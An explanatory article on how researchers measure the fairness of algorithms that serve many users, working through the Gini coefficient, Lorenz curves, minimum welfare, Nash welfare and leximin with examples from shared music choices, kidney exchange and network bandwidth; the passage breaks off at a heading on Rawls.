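# Measuring an algorithm's fairness across its users: the Gini coefficient and the utility of the worst-off user

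## What is there to measure when an algorithm serves many users?

Many algorithms serve a group of people at once, and serve some of them better than others. Researchers summarise how the benefit is distributed across users with a few numbers, most often the Gini coefficient and minimum welfare. The Gini coefficient, which economists have long used for income and wealth, combines the gaps between all users into one figure, where 0 means that everyone benefits equally. Minimum welfare is the benefit that the worst-off user receives. Researchers use both to compare algorithms that aim only to maximise total benefit with algorithms that also take its distribution into account. Both are hard to interpret without knowing how the benefit is defined and what the algorithm could choose.

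### One shared choice, or a resource to divide

In some problems the algorithm makes a single choice that applies to every user. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) gives the example of a system that picks the background music for a shared workplace each day. If it optimises average engagement, it will drift towards what the largest group likes, and a few people will sit through music they dislike for months. Decisions about burdens can have the same form. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the siting of landfills, power plants and highways, where a community must settle on one outcome and the people living nearby bear the harm.

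In other problems the algorithm divides something scarce. Kidneys are a well-studied case. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible, so exchange programmes look for patient–donor pairs who can swap donors. The surgeries in a swap have to happen at the same time, so programmes mostly keep to groups of two or three pairs, and some pairs fit into no group. Ride platforms divide passengers among drivers, and *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) uses an objective meant to discourage assignments that leave a driver without passengers. Companies that run large language models divide computing time among incoming requests. Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *eFAIR* that a scheduler can achieve high total output while individual requests wait.

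Dividing a resource is mathematically a special case of making a shared choice, such as picking a playlist. Cookson and colleagues show this by treating each way of handing out the items whole as one option for the whole group to choose from, where each person values only what they receive. Two items and three people, for example, give nine options. A lottery over those options gives each person the same expected benefit as splitting the items into fractions would. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) had earlier made a similar generalisation for indivisible items. The same measures therefore cover both problems, although the trade-offs feel different in practice because a song can please a whole room, whereas a kidney goes to one patient.

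### Utilities and policies

Utility, in this literature, is a number for how well one user does under an algorithm, and it need not measure happiness. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) uses the probability that a patient-donor pair gets into a swap. Ahmed and Ghasemi use twice the probability that a user would prefer an option to their favourite, so the favourite scores 1 and an option they would never prefer to it scores 0.

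Peng and colleagues define utility more elaborately. They take the speed at which a request's output arrives, including waiting time, and divide it by the product of two numbers: the speed the request would reach if it had the machine to itself, and a weight for the level of service it should get. In their example, three requests each receive 20 tokens (fragments of words) a second. Running alone, the first would reach 100 tokens a second and the other two 50. The third has a weight of 1.5 and the others 1, so their utilities are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.27. The first request has half the utility of the second at the same raw speed, so the choice of utility can decide whether an algorithm is judged fair.

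Calling one user worse off than another also means comparing utilities between people, and economists have long disagreed about whether this is legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* recounts how John Hicks, Nicholas Kaldor and others tried to do without such comparisons, which left them with little beyond the Pareto principle. A Pareto improvement makes at least one user better off and none worse off. It is hard to object to one, but most real changes help some people and hurt others, and the principle can't rank those. The Gini coefficient and minimum welfare can, but only by assuming that utilities are comparable between people.

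A policy is a rule, possibly random, by which an algorithm chooses an outcome or divides a resource. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) defines a user's utility under a random policy as the average value of the options to that user, weighted by each option's probability. A listener who rates jazz at 1 and pop at 0.2 has a utility of 0.6 if a fair coin decides which one plays. The utility vector lists all users' utilities under one policy.

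A small example from Chang and colleagues, with four patient–donor pairs, illustrates these terms. Either pairs 1 and 2 swap kidneys, or pairs 2, 3 and 4 do; pair 2 cannot take part in both swaps. A programme that maximises the number of transplants always picks the three-way swap, which gives the utility vector (0, 1, 1, 1), so pair 1 never gets a kidney. This is a utilitarian algorithm, one that maximises the sum of users' utilities (or, equivalently when the number of users is fixed, their mean). Suppose instead that the programme holds a lottery and picks the three-way swap with probability *x*. The vector becomes (1 − *x*, 1, *x*, *x*) and the expected number of transplants is 2 + *x*, so giving pair 1 any chance lowers the expected total. At *x* = 1/2 every pair has at least an even chance, and the expected total falls from 3 to 2.5. An algorithm that would choose such a lottery is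 fairness-aware, meaning that its objective or its constraints take account of how utility is distributed.

The worry about pair 1 also arises in real programmes. The survey *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) notes that when a programme maximises only the number of transplants, the same hard-to-match patients can lose out run after run. How much fairness reduces the number of transplants depends on the structure of the problem. If a programme allows only two-way swaps and counts every transplant equally, there is no reduction, because every pair that can swap with another belongs to at least one of the largest possible sets of swaps. A lottery among those sets gives each of these pairs a chance of a transplant while keeping the total at its maximum.

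Both measures take only the vector of expected utilities as input, so they ignore some things that people care about. One is whether chance leaves some users better off than others. Suppose one coin toss gives a utility of 1 to one of two users and 0 to the other, while a second toss gives both users 1 or both 0. The vector of expected utilities is (0.5, 0.5) in either case, but only the first toss leaves one user ahead of the other. Economists have not settled how a measure of social welfare should treat the two cases.

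Another thing to measure is how much say each user gets. Caiata and colleagues imagine two children who both rank the car's front seat first, the back right second and the back left third. One child always sits back right while the other alternates between front and back left. Their average satisfaction can be equal, even though only one of them ever sits in front. The paper therefore treats an equal share in the decision as a goal separate from good outcomes.

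### Individual users and protected groups

Much of the public argument about algorithmic fairness concerns groups, such as races or sexes, rather than individual users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of it to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and that US officials use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The news site ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. By another standard, the tool treated the two groups alike, because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that an imperfect tool can almost never meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

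Standards of this kind compare rates or averages between groups, but individual outcomes can be very unequal even when the averages are equal. If the two members of one group have utilities of 9 and 1, and the two members of another have 5 each, both groups average 5. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, used a family of measures that split total inequality exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. They found that methods aimed only at reducing inequality between groups can increase inequality within them, sometimes so much that overall inequality is higher than with an ordinary algorithm. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle.

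Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, object that group measures require someone to decide which groups deserve protection, with no clear principle for doing so. Measures across individual users avoid that decision, but a Gini coefficient does not show whether the badly served users all belong to the same minority.

### Five users and three policies

Suppose an algorithm chooses the office music for five users and can follow one of three policies. Each user's utility is their rating of the music out of ten. Policy A plays what four people enjoy and the fifth cannot stand. Policy B is a compromise. Policy C plays something bland that everyone rates at 4.

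| Policy | Utility vector | Sum | Minimum welfare | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 8, 7, 1 | 35 | 1 | 0.229 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 6, 5 | 32 | 5 | 0.0625 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two users' utilities divided by twice the mean utility. A lower value means the utilities are more equal. A has the highest sum of utilities, B has the highest minimum welfare, and C has the lowest Gini coefficient.

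Moving from A to B lowers the first four users' utilities by 3, 2, 1 and 1 and raises the fifth user's by 4, for a net loss of 3. People can reasonably prefer either policy, depending on whether they care more about the total or about the fifth user. Every user does better under B than under C, so moving from C to B is a Pareto improvement. C still has the better Gini coefficient, because the coefficient depends only on how users' utilities compare with one another.

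### Inequality indices and welfare functions

An inequality index, such as the Gini coefficient, measures only how unequal a utility vector is, and a lower value means more equal. A welfare function measures how good the vector is overall, and a higher value is better. The sum and the minimum of the users' utilities are two very different welfare functions. If every user's utility doubles, the sum and the minimum both double, but the Gini coefficient does not change.

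Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, warn that equality is not the same as fairness, and suggest inequality indices for cases where an equal distribution is itself the main goal. This distinction is easy to miss when researchers have fairness-aware algorithms maximise one minus the Gini coefficient, as they often do and as Chang and colleagues do. Because higher values are then better, the measure looks like a welfare function, but it still doesn't measure how much utility there is. Chang and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a kidney lottery in which no pair ever gets a transplant has a Gini coefficient of 0.

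In 1969 the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed a method for deriving an inequality index from a welfare function, and Anthony Atkinson and Amartya Sen made it popular. For any welfare function that counts inequality as a loss, there is a level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual vector of utilities. That level lies below the mean whenever the vector is unequal. The shortfall divided by the mean is an inequality index, and the mean multiplied by one minus the index gives back a measure of welfare.

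Nash welfare, for example, is the product of users' utilities. It can also be stated as their geometric mean (for five users, the fifth root of the product), which always ranks policies in the same order. It is named after John Nash, who studied the product in his work on bargaining. For the three policies, the products are 5,040, 10,290 and 1,024, and the geometric means are about 5.50, 6.35 and 4. By this standard, policy A is as good as giving everyone 5.50, which is 21% below its mean of 7. The shortfall is under 1% for B and zero for C. This shortfall is the index derived from Nash welfare, and it puts C first, as the Gini coefficient does, whereas Nash welfare itself puts B first and C last.

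Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, place Nash welfare, the product of users' utilities, between the sum and the minimum. The four-pair kidney example fits this ordering: maximising the sum means always choosing the three-way swap, maximising the minimum means choosing it half the time, and maximising Nash welfare means choosing it two times in three. The product can also distinguish between policies that have the same sum and the same minimum. In 2016 a user of Spliddit, a website that divides goods among people, asked why it had split five equally valued items among three people as 3, 1 and 1. That split and a split of 2, 2 and 1 both have a sum of 5 and a minimum of 1, but the product is 3 for the first and 4 for the second. Spliddit switched to Nash welfare that May.

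Multiplying one user's utilities by a constant does not change which policy has the highest Nash welfare, which is convenient when people rate things on their own scales. Chen and Hooker doubt that this is an advantage, because the axiom behind it arguably rules out the comparisons between people needed to judge fairness. Nash welfare can also stay the same when utilities become much more unequal. Two users with utilities of 4 each have a product of 16, and so do two users with 1 and 16, or 0.1 and 160. But if any user gets nothing, the product is 0, however well everyone else does.

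## How is the Gini coefficient computed, and what makes it a measure of inequality?

The music policies' Gini coefficients, 0.229 for Policy A and 0.0625 for Policy B, come from a method that economists devised for money. In 1905 the American economist Max Lorenz introduced a curve showing what share of a country's wealth each fraction of its people holds, and in 1912 the Italian statistician Corrado Gini published his coefficient. Subramanian (2025), in *Some Considerations Relating to the Measurement and Mitigation of Inequality*, still counts it among the most popular measures of income inequality. The arithmetic doesn't depend on money, so it works just as well on ratings of office music.

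### From the Lorenz curve to a single number

Policy A's Lorenz curve is drawn from a running total of the users' utilities, sorted from worst-off to best-off: 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The worst-off user holds 1 of the 35 units, the two worst-off together hold 8, and so on.

| Worst-off share of users | Running total, A | Share of utility, A | Running total, B | Share of utility, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
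| 20% | 1 | 2.9% | 5 | 15.6% |
| 40% | 8 | 22.9% | 11 | 34.4% |
| 60% | 16 | 45.7% | 18 | 56.3% |
| 80% | 25 | 71.4% | 25 | 78.1% |
| 100% | 35 | 100% | 32 | 100% |

The curve plots the cumulative share of utility against the cumulative share of users, starting with the worst-off, and joins the points with straight lines from zero. If all five users had the same utility, the worst-off 20% would hold 20% of the total, the worst-off 40% would hold 40%, and so on, so the curve would be a straight diagonal. Policy A's curve is well below that diagonal, and Policy B's is only a little below it.

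The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, as a fraction of the triangle under the diagonal. That triangle has an area of one half, so the coefficient equals one minus twice the area under the curve. The area under Policy A's curve divides into five strips, each 0.2 wide, with average heights of 0.014, 0.129, 0.343, 0.586 and 0.857. Their areas add up to 0.3857, so Policy A's coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.3857 = 0.229. The area under Policy B's curve is 0.46875, so its coefficient is 0.0625.

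The average gap between users leads to the same number without any drawing. Policy A has ten pairs of users, and their gaps add up to 40; the unhappy fifth user accounts for 30 of that. The usual formula averages over all 25 ways of picking a first user and then a second, including the same user twice. Each real pair therefore counts twice, and the average gap is 80/25, or 3.2. Dividing by twice the mean utility of 7 gives 0.229. For Policy B the gaps add up to 10, the average is 0.8, and 0.8 divided by 12.8 is 0.0625. (Averaging over the ten real pairs alone would give 0.286 for Policy A. The two versions converge as the number of users grows, but the difference matters for small samples.)

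A third method multiplies each user's utility by a number that depends only on the user's position in the sorted list. When we add up the gaps, each utility is added once for every user below and subtracted once for every user above, so the user in position *i* of *n* has the multiplier 2*i* − *n* − 1. With five users the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. For Policy A the weighted sum is −4 − 14 + 0 + 18 + 40, which is 40 again. Dividing by the number of users times the total utility, 5 × 35, gives 0.229. For Policy B the weighted sum is 10, and 10/160 is 0.0625. This is the fastest method for a large service, since sorting is the only slow step.

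The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives another interpretation of the Gini coefficient. Suppose we pick two users at random, allowing the same one twice, and note the lower of their two utilities. Under Policy A, this lower value averages 5.4, which is 22.9% below the mean of 7. The Gini coefficient always equals this percentage shortfall. It is therefore an index of the kind Kolm proposed, derived from a welfare function under which Policy A is as good as giving everyone 5.4. This function belongs to the generalised Gini welfare family.

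The coefficient is largest when one user has all the utility. The Lorenz curve then stays at zero until the last user, where it rises to 100%, leaving a triangle of area 1/(2*n*) beneath it. The coefficient is therefore (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.5 for two users, 0.8 for five, and just under 1 for a million. These maximums assume that no utility is negative; with negative utilities, the coefficient can exceed 1. Because the maximum depends on the number of users, intuitions from national statistics can be misleading. Around 2008, Gini coefficients for income after taxes and benefits in the mostly rich countries of the OECD ranged from about 0.25 in Denmark to 0.48 in Mexico. Policy A, at 0.229, looks more equal than Denmark, although its worst-off user gets a tenth of what the best-off user gets.

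### The properties economists ask for

Many formulas give 0 when all the values in a list are equal and a larger number when they are not. Economists choose among these formulas using principles that a measure of inequality should satisfy, and the Gini coefficient satisfies the standard ones.

Anonymity means that the coefficient depends only on the utilities, not on who has them. Policy A would have the same coefficient if the first user were the one who couldn't stand the music, or if the person with a utility of 1 had been treated badly by every earlier system in the office.

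Independence of scale means that multiplying every utility by the same number leaves the coefficient unchanged, so ratings out of a hundred give the same coefficient as ratings out of ten. This principle was disputed from the start. Amiel and Cowell (2001), in *Risk and Inequality Perceptions*, quote the British economist Hugh Dalton, who argued in 1920 that raising all incomes by the same proportion reduces inequality. Others think that inequality stays the same when everyone gains the same amount, which conflicts with independence of scale. For example, adding 5 to each of the utilities 5, 8 and 10 lowers their Gini coefficient from 0.145 to 0.088.

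Independence of population size means that copying every user does not change the coefficient. Utilities of 5, 8 and 10 give 0.145, and so do 5, 5, 8, 8, 10 and 10. This property also explains why the maximum depends on the number of users. The coefficient is the same when one of two users holds all the utility as when two of four users split it equally, but four users can be more unequal than that, because one of them could hold everything.

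The Gini coefficient measures inequality mainly because it satisfies the transfer principle. Under this principle, moving utility from a better-off user to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, should count as fairer. If Policy A's top user went from 10 to 9 and its bottom user from 1 to 2, the coefficient would fall from 0.229 to 0.183. Enjoyment can't literally be moved from one person to another, so for algorithms we use the principle to compare two utility vectors that differ as if it had been.

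### When every index agrees

Many other indices satisfy these principles, including the one derived from Nash welfare. In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Winship and Schwartz criticized most sociologists for assuming that all measures of inequality would rank distributions in the same order. The measures sometimes agree, and the Lorenz curve shows when they do.

Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, compared distributions with the same mean. If one Lorenz curve lies above the other and they never cross, the higher curve is ranked as more equal by every index that counts a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as reducing inequality. If the curves cross, some of these indices will rank one distribution as more equal and some the other.

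A transfer raises the Lorenz curve between the positions of the two users involved and leaves the rest unchanged, so a series of transfers can only raise the curve. Atkinson showed that the reverse also holds: a series of transfers can turn any distribution into any other that has the same mean and a higher Lorenz curve. An index that satisfies the transfer principle falls with each transfer, so it must be lower for the distribution with the higher curve. When two curves cross, no series of transfers leads from either distribution to the other, and the transfer principle doesn't determine which is more equal.

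Policies A and B have different means, but rescaling B's utilities to a mean of 7 does not affect any scale-independent index. B's curve lies above A's at every point in the table, so all such indices rank B as more equal. Suppose Policy D gives the five users 12, 11, 5, 4 and 3, for a total of 35, the same as A's. D's worst-off user has 3 units, compared with 1 under A, but its two worst-off users together have 7, compared with 8 under A, so the curves cross. D's Gini coefficient is 0.286, which makes it less equal than A. The index derived from Nash welfare puts D's shortfall at 14% and A's at 21%, which makes D more equal. Both calculations are correct, and choosing between their rankings requires a value judgement about whether lifting the worst-off user makes up for a wider divide among everyone else.

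Very different distributions can have the same Gini coefficient. *utilitarian inequality metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists imaginary countries that all have a coefficient of 0.1. In one, 90% of people have the same income and the other 10% have nothing. In another, half the people earn one and a half times what the other half earn. Their Lorenz curves cross, and the post calls the country with destitute people much worse. Most readers would probably agree, but the coefficient does not distinguish the two. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) calls it unfortunate that the Gini is used so widely in public debate with virtually no mention of the value judgements it contains.

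### Ranks count, and poverty doesn't

We can see the value judgement in the Gini coefficient by following how a transfer changes the pairwise gaps. Suppose one user gives a unit of utility to another. For anyone who remains better off than both, the gap with the giver grows by a unit and the gap with the recipient shrinks by a unit, so the changes cancel. They also cancel for anyone who remains worse off than both.

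For anyone ranked between the giver and the receiver, the gaps to both shrink, and so does the gap between those two. The sum of the gaps therefore falls by two units for each position that separates giver from receiver, whatever their utilities are.

In Policy A, moving 0.2 from the user with 7 to the user with 1 lowers the Gini coefficient by 0.0023. Moving 0.2 from the user with 10 to the user with 9 lowers it by the same amount, because the users in each pair are one position apart when ranked by utility. The index derived from Nash welfare falls from 21.4% to 19.0% after the first transfer but hardly changes after the second. A designer who tunes an algorithm to minimise the Gini coefficient would therefore treat the two transfers as equally good, even though the first helps a very badly off user and the second evens out two well-off ones.

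Aaberge and colleagues credit Atkinson's 1970 paper with the related finding that the Gini is particularly sensitive to transfers in the middle of a typical income distribution. Most incomes fall there, so two people whose incomes differ by a given amount have many others between them. If thirty users have utilities between 6 and 8 and none has a utility between 1 and 3, a small transfer from a user at 8 to one at 6 lowers the coefficient 31 times as much as the same transfer from a user at 3 to one at 1.

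### Groups, and why Speicher and colleagues chose another index

In 2018 Speicher and colleagues applied economists' inequality indices to algorithms that make predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Earlier work had mostly defined conditions that an algorithm either meets or fails, but Speicher and colleagues wanted to know which of two unfair algorithms is more unfair. They gave each person a benefit score and measured how unequal the scores were. A person scores 1 if they get the outcome they deserve, 2 if they get a good outcome they don't deserve, and 0 if the algorithm wrongly denies them a good outcome.

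In their example, two algorithms each judge ten people. The first gives two people 0, six people 1 and two people 2, and the second gives three people 0, four people 1 and three people 2. Their index is 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The Gini coefficients are in the same order, at 0.32 and 0.42. This follows from Atkinson's result, because moving one unit from a person with 2 to a person with 0 turns the second set of scores into the first.

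They listed the Gini coefficient among the candidates but chose a family called generalised entropy indices. Each index is computed by dividing each person's benefit by the mean, raising the result to a chosen power α, subtracting 1, averaging over everyone, and dividing by α(α − 1). Their experiments used α = 2. The attraction was that these indices split exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within groups. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average. They also cited a theorem by the economist Anthony Shorrocks, which shows that this is the only family of smooth indices that split this way and don't depend on scale or population size.

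The Gini coefficient does not split like this into inequality within groups and inequality between them. In the earlier example, one group has utilities of 9 and 1 and the other has 5 and 5, so their averages are equal and inequality between the groups is zero. The Gini coefficient is 0.4 within the first group, 0 within the second, and 0.3 for all four users together. The average of the two groups' coefficients, weighted by size, is only 0.2. The remaining third of the total comes from gaps between users in different groups, such as the one between 9 and 5, which exist even though the groups' averages are equal. The entropy index with α = 2 is 0.32 in the first group, 0 in the second and 0.16 overall, which is exactly the average of the two groups' values.

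The Gini coefficient doesn't always split exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them, and this can mislead an auditor. Suppose one group has utilities of 3, 4 and 10 and another has 8 and 8. An update changes the first group to 1, 7 and 9 and leaves the second alone. Neither group's average changes, and the Gini coefficient within the first group rises from 0.275 to 0.314. Yet the coefficient for all five users falls from 0.218 to 0.206. The user at 10 loses one unit to the user at 4, and this transfer lowers the coefficient more when the two users at 8 are ranked between them. An index that splits exactly would have to rise.

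Because the entropy index splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between groups, Speicher and colleagues could also show that dividing people more finely, say by race and gender instead of race alone, never reduces the between-group part. When each person is their own group, all the inequality is between groups. But the entropy index is harder to interpret than the Gini coefficient. Someone has to choose α, and with α = 2 the index can reach (*n* − 1)/2, which is 2 for five users and nearly 500,000 for a million. The Gini coefficient stays between 0 and 1 for non-negative utilities.

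### Do people accept the transfer principle?

Atkinson's result and most of the case for the Gini coefficient depend on the transfer principle. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, tested whether people agree with it. They gave a questionnaire to 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany, most of whom had studied some economics but had not taken a course on measuring inequality. One part showed pairs of income lists and asked which was more unequal, and the other described the same kinds of change in words. Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, sets out their questions and the answers, and repeated the study with about 130 students in Warsaw.

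| Principle | Agreed, number questions | Agreed, verbal question |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of scale | 37% | 47% |
| Independence of population size | 58% | 66% |
| Transfer principle | 35% | 60% |
| Consistency when groups merge | 57% | 40% |

The numerical question on transfers compared incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 with incomes of 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13. Moving one unit from the person with 7 to the person with 4 lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.343 to 0.331. Only 35% of the students said that inequality had fallen, and 42% said it had risen. In Warsaw, 38% said it had fallen and 42% said it had risen.

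Jancewicz then interviewed some of the students whose answers looked odd. Most hadn't noticed that a transfer had taken place. Several pointed out that the first list is perfectly regular and that the change leaves the poorest person further behind the rest. When she showed them that their two answers conflicted, they reluctantly changed one, though one student kept the principle and made an exception for this case. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from confusion, but the complaint about the poorest person is accurate, since the transfer raised an income of 4 to 5 and left the lowest at 1.

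Later studies support that reading. In *Attitudes towards risk and inequality*, Amiel and Cowell (2000) asked 587 students in seven countries how transfers would affect inequality among people with incomes of 2, 5, 9, 20 and 30. When one unit went from the richest person to the poorest, 74% said that inequality fell, compared with 40% when it went from the person with 9 to the person with 5. Only 17% answered every question as the transfer principle requires.

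Students are an unusual sample, so Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent*, put similar questions to 1,028 people chosen to represent the French population. Respondents agreed that a transfer reduced inequality in 38% of answers, saw no difference in 42%, and said inequality had risen in 20%. Many struggled with the task, and fewer than half correctly answered every test question, in which one list was perfectly equal. Among the 448 who did, agreement was 52% overall, 67% for transfers from the richest person to the poorest, and 39% for transfers that involved neither.

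Aymeric and Magdalou also estimated how much weight each of those 448 people gave to each position in the income ranking. With five people, the Gini coefficient corresponds to weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, from poorest to richest. A single parameter controls how steeply the weights fall, and it equals 2 for the Gini. The median estimate across respondents was 2.23 by one method and 2.04 by another, so the Gini is close to the median view. But the middle half of estimates ran from 1.31 to 6.31 by the first method, so many respondents would rank the same income distributions differently. A model with weights based on rank also fitted about 70% of respondents better than one based on the level of income, which favours the Gini over Atkinson's index. When the weights could take any shape, however, only 10% to 36% of respondents had weights consistent with the transfer principle.

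## What does the utility of the worst-off user measure?

Several of the students Jancewicz interviewed judged a list of incomes by how far behind its poorest person was. Minimum welfare goes further and counts only the utility of the worst-off user. The maximin rule chooses the policy with the highest minimum welfare, which among the three music policies is B.

### An amount instead of a ratio

Minimum welfare has the same units as utility, so it can be read as the utility that every user is guaranteed. In the kidney lottery, where utility is the chance of a transplant, a minimum of 0.5 means every pair has at least an even chance. A Gini coefficient gives no such guarantee, because a lottery in which no pair ever gets a transplant has a perfect coefficient of 0. The minimum welfare of that lottery is also 0, the worst possible value.

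Making every user better off always raises the minimum utility, because the user who is worst off after the change had at least the old minimum before it and has gained since. Moving from C to B, for example, raises the minimum from 4 to 5, even though the Gini coefficient gets worse. A Pareto improvement, which makes at least one user better off and none worse off, may leave the minimum unchanged but never lowers it.

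Kolm's method also turns minimum welfare into an inequality index. If only the worst-off user counts, Policy A is as good as giving every user a utility of 1, which is 86% below A's mean of 7. The shortfall is 22% for B and zero for C. With the Gini coefficient, A's shortfall was only 23%.

### What the minimum leaves out

Minimum welfare depends on one user, and the others can gain or lose a great deal without changing it.

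| Utility vector | Sum | Minimum welfare | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 6, 5 (Policy B) | 32 | 5 | 0.0625 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 20 | 40 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Maximin rates these three vectors as equally good. Yet the first two are both Pareto improvements on the third, and most people would have a firm opinion about which of the first two is fairer. Ogryczak explains in *Bicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation* that this happens because the minimum never decreases when one user gains, but need not increase either. An algorithm that maximises the minimum may therefore return a policy that could be changed to help somebody without making anyone else worse off.

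If a policy gives every user the same utility and no available policy is a Pareto improvement on it, maximin selects only that policy and any others that give every user the same utility as it does. Any other policy with at least as high a minimum would give every user at least as much utility and some user more, so it would be a Pareto improvement.

Most transfers from a better-off user to a worse-off one also leave the minimum unchanged. In Policy A, moving a little utility to the user with 1 raises the minimum, but only four of the ten pairs of users include that person. In a service with a million users and a single worst-off one, only about one pair in 500,000 includes the worst-off user. If several users are tied for the lowest utility, a transfer to just one of them doesn't change the minimum. In the second vector, for example, moving 3 units from the user with 20 to a user with 5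 lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.3 to 0.27 but leaves the minimum at 5. Chen and Hooker therefore describe the minimum as meeting the transfer principle "almost vacuously", since it meets only a weak version, which requires that such a transfer never make the measure worse.

Maximin can greatly lower total utility when some people are hard to help. Suppose a clinic has 102 hours of treatment for three patients. Two of them gain 1 unit of utility from each hour, and the third, who has an incurable disease, gains 0.01. Maximin gives the third patient 100 hours and the others one hour each, so everyone has a utility of 1.

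Now suppose the clinic limits each patient to 50 hours. The third patient can then reach a utility of only 0.5, so the minimum cannot be higher. Half an hour each for the other two is enough to satisfy maximin, which gives the clinic no reason to use the remaining 51 hours.

### Leximin

The usual fix is leximin, which compares the worst-off users first, then the second worst-off, and so on until it finds a difference. In the clinic with the limit, leximin gives the third patient 50 hours and the other two 26 each, which wastes no hours. Without the limit, it gives the same result as maximin, and the third patient still gets 100 hours.

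Leximin also separates the vectors in the table. Policy B and the vector with the 20 both have a lowest utility of 5, but their second-lowest utilities are 6 and 5 respectively, so B ranks higher despite its lower total. Zaker (2026) notes in *Computing welfare and fairness in allocating identical goods with entitlements* that a maximin allocation can leave room for a Pareto improvement, whereas a leximin allocation never does. If a user gains and nobody loses, at least one entry in the sorted list of utilities rises and none falls, so leximin ranks the new list higher. Leximin satisfies the transfer principle for a similar reason, because the first entry to change in the sorted list always rises.

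The drawback of leximin is that it ranks policies without giving a single number to report. When utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 9, we can make one by writing the utilities as digits, sorted from lowest to highest. Policy B becomes 56,777 and C becomes 44,444, and the policy with the larger number always ranks higher under leximin. This gives the worst-off user a weight of 10,000, the next a weight of 1,000, and so on, which makes it an extreme member of the generalised Gini welfare family. With a thousand users, the number would have a thousand digits. Chen and Hooker consider a similar method impractical for most purposes because of its enormous coefficients. The alternative is to solve a series of problems, first maximising the lowest utility, then holding it there while maximising the second lowest, and so on.

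In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond stated the equity condition that distinguishes leximin. It concerns two utility vectors that differ for only two users, one of whom is worse off than the other in both. If the first vector gives the worse-off user more and the better-off user less, Hammond's condition requires us to judge it at least as good as the second. This holds whatever the sizes of the gain and the loss, whereas the transfer principle applies only when they are equal.

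Leximin is the only ranking of utility vectors that satisfies Hammond's condition, anonymity, and the requirement that every Pareto improvement counts as better. We can see how strong this combination is by starting with three users at 0, 100 and 100:

1. Raise the first user from 0 to 0.5 and lower the second from 100 to 0.9. Hammond's condition says that this is no worse.
2. Raise the first user from 0.5 to 0.8 and lower the third from 100 to 0.9. This is no worse either, and the vector is now 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9.
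3. Raise everyone to 1, which is a Pareto improvement.

So 1, 1 and 1 must rank above 0, 100 and 100, even though the total falls from 200 to 3. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same comparison for any number of users and calls the ranking debatable. Anyone who rejects it has to give up one of the conditions. Hammond's is the obvious one, since it puts no limit on how much the better-off user may lose.

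### Sharing a network link

Network engineers have long used leximin, which they call max-min fairness. Suppose three users share a link that carries 12 megabits per second. The first is on a voice call that needs 2, the second is watching a video that needs 4, and the third is downloading a large file and could use 10. Their needs add up to 16, so the link can't meet all of them.

The standard method is water-filling. It starts all three rates at zero and raises them together, like the water level in connected tanks. When each rate reaches 2, the call has all it needs, so its rate stops rising. The other two rise until each reaches 4, when the video also has enough. The link is now carrying 10, and the remaining 2 go to the download, so the final rates are 2, 4 and 6.

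Only the user downloading the file wants more, and any increase would have to come from someone with a lower rate. The allocation is therefore max-min fair, meaning that nobody can gain except at the expense of someone who has the same amount or less. Maximin alone would allow much worse results. The call can't use more than 2, so rates of 2, 2 and 2 achieve the highest possible minimum but leave half of the link idle.

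Water-filling also gives users no reason to exaggerate their needs. If the link instead divided its capacity in proportion to requests, the rates would be 1.5, 3 and 7.5, and the third user could get more than 11 by claiming to need 100. Under water-filling, that user would still get 6. In a network with many links, water-filling raises the rates of all connections together and stops raising each one when a link on its path is full.

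Processor cores, vaccine doses and seats in a parliament come in whole units, and recipients may be entitled to different shares of them. Zaker accounts for unequal entitlements by dividing each recipient's utility by their entitlement before looking for the lowest. A user with a utility of 6 and an entitlement of 2 then counts as worse off than a user with a utility of 4 and an entitlement of 1. For identical items, Zaker gives a fast algorithm that finds a leximin allocation, even when each extra unit brings less benefit than the last.

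### What Rawls proposed

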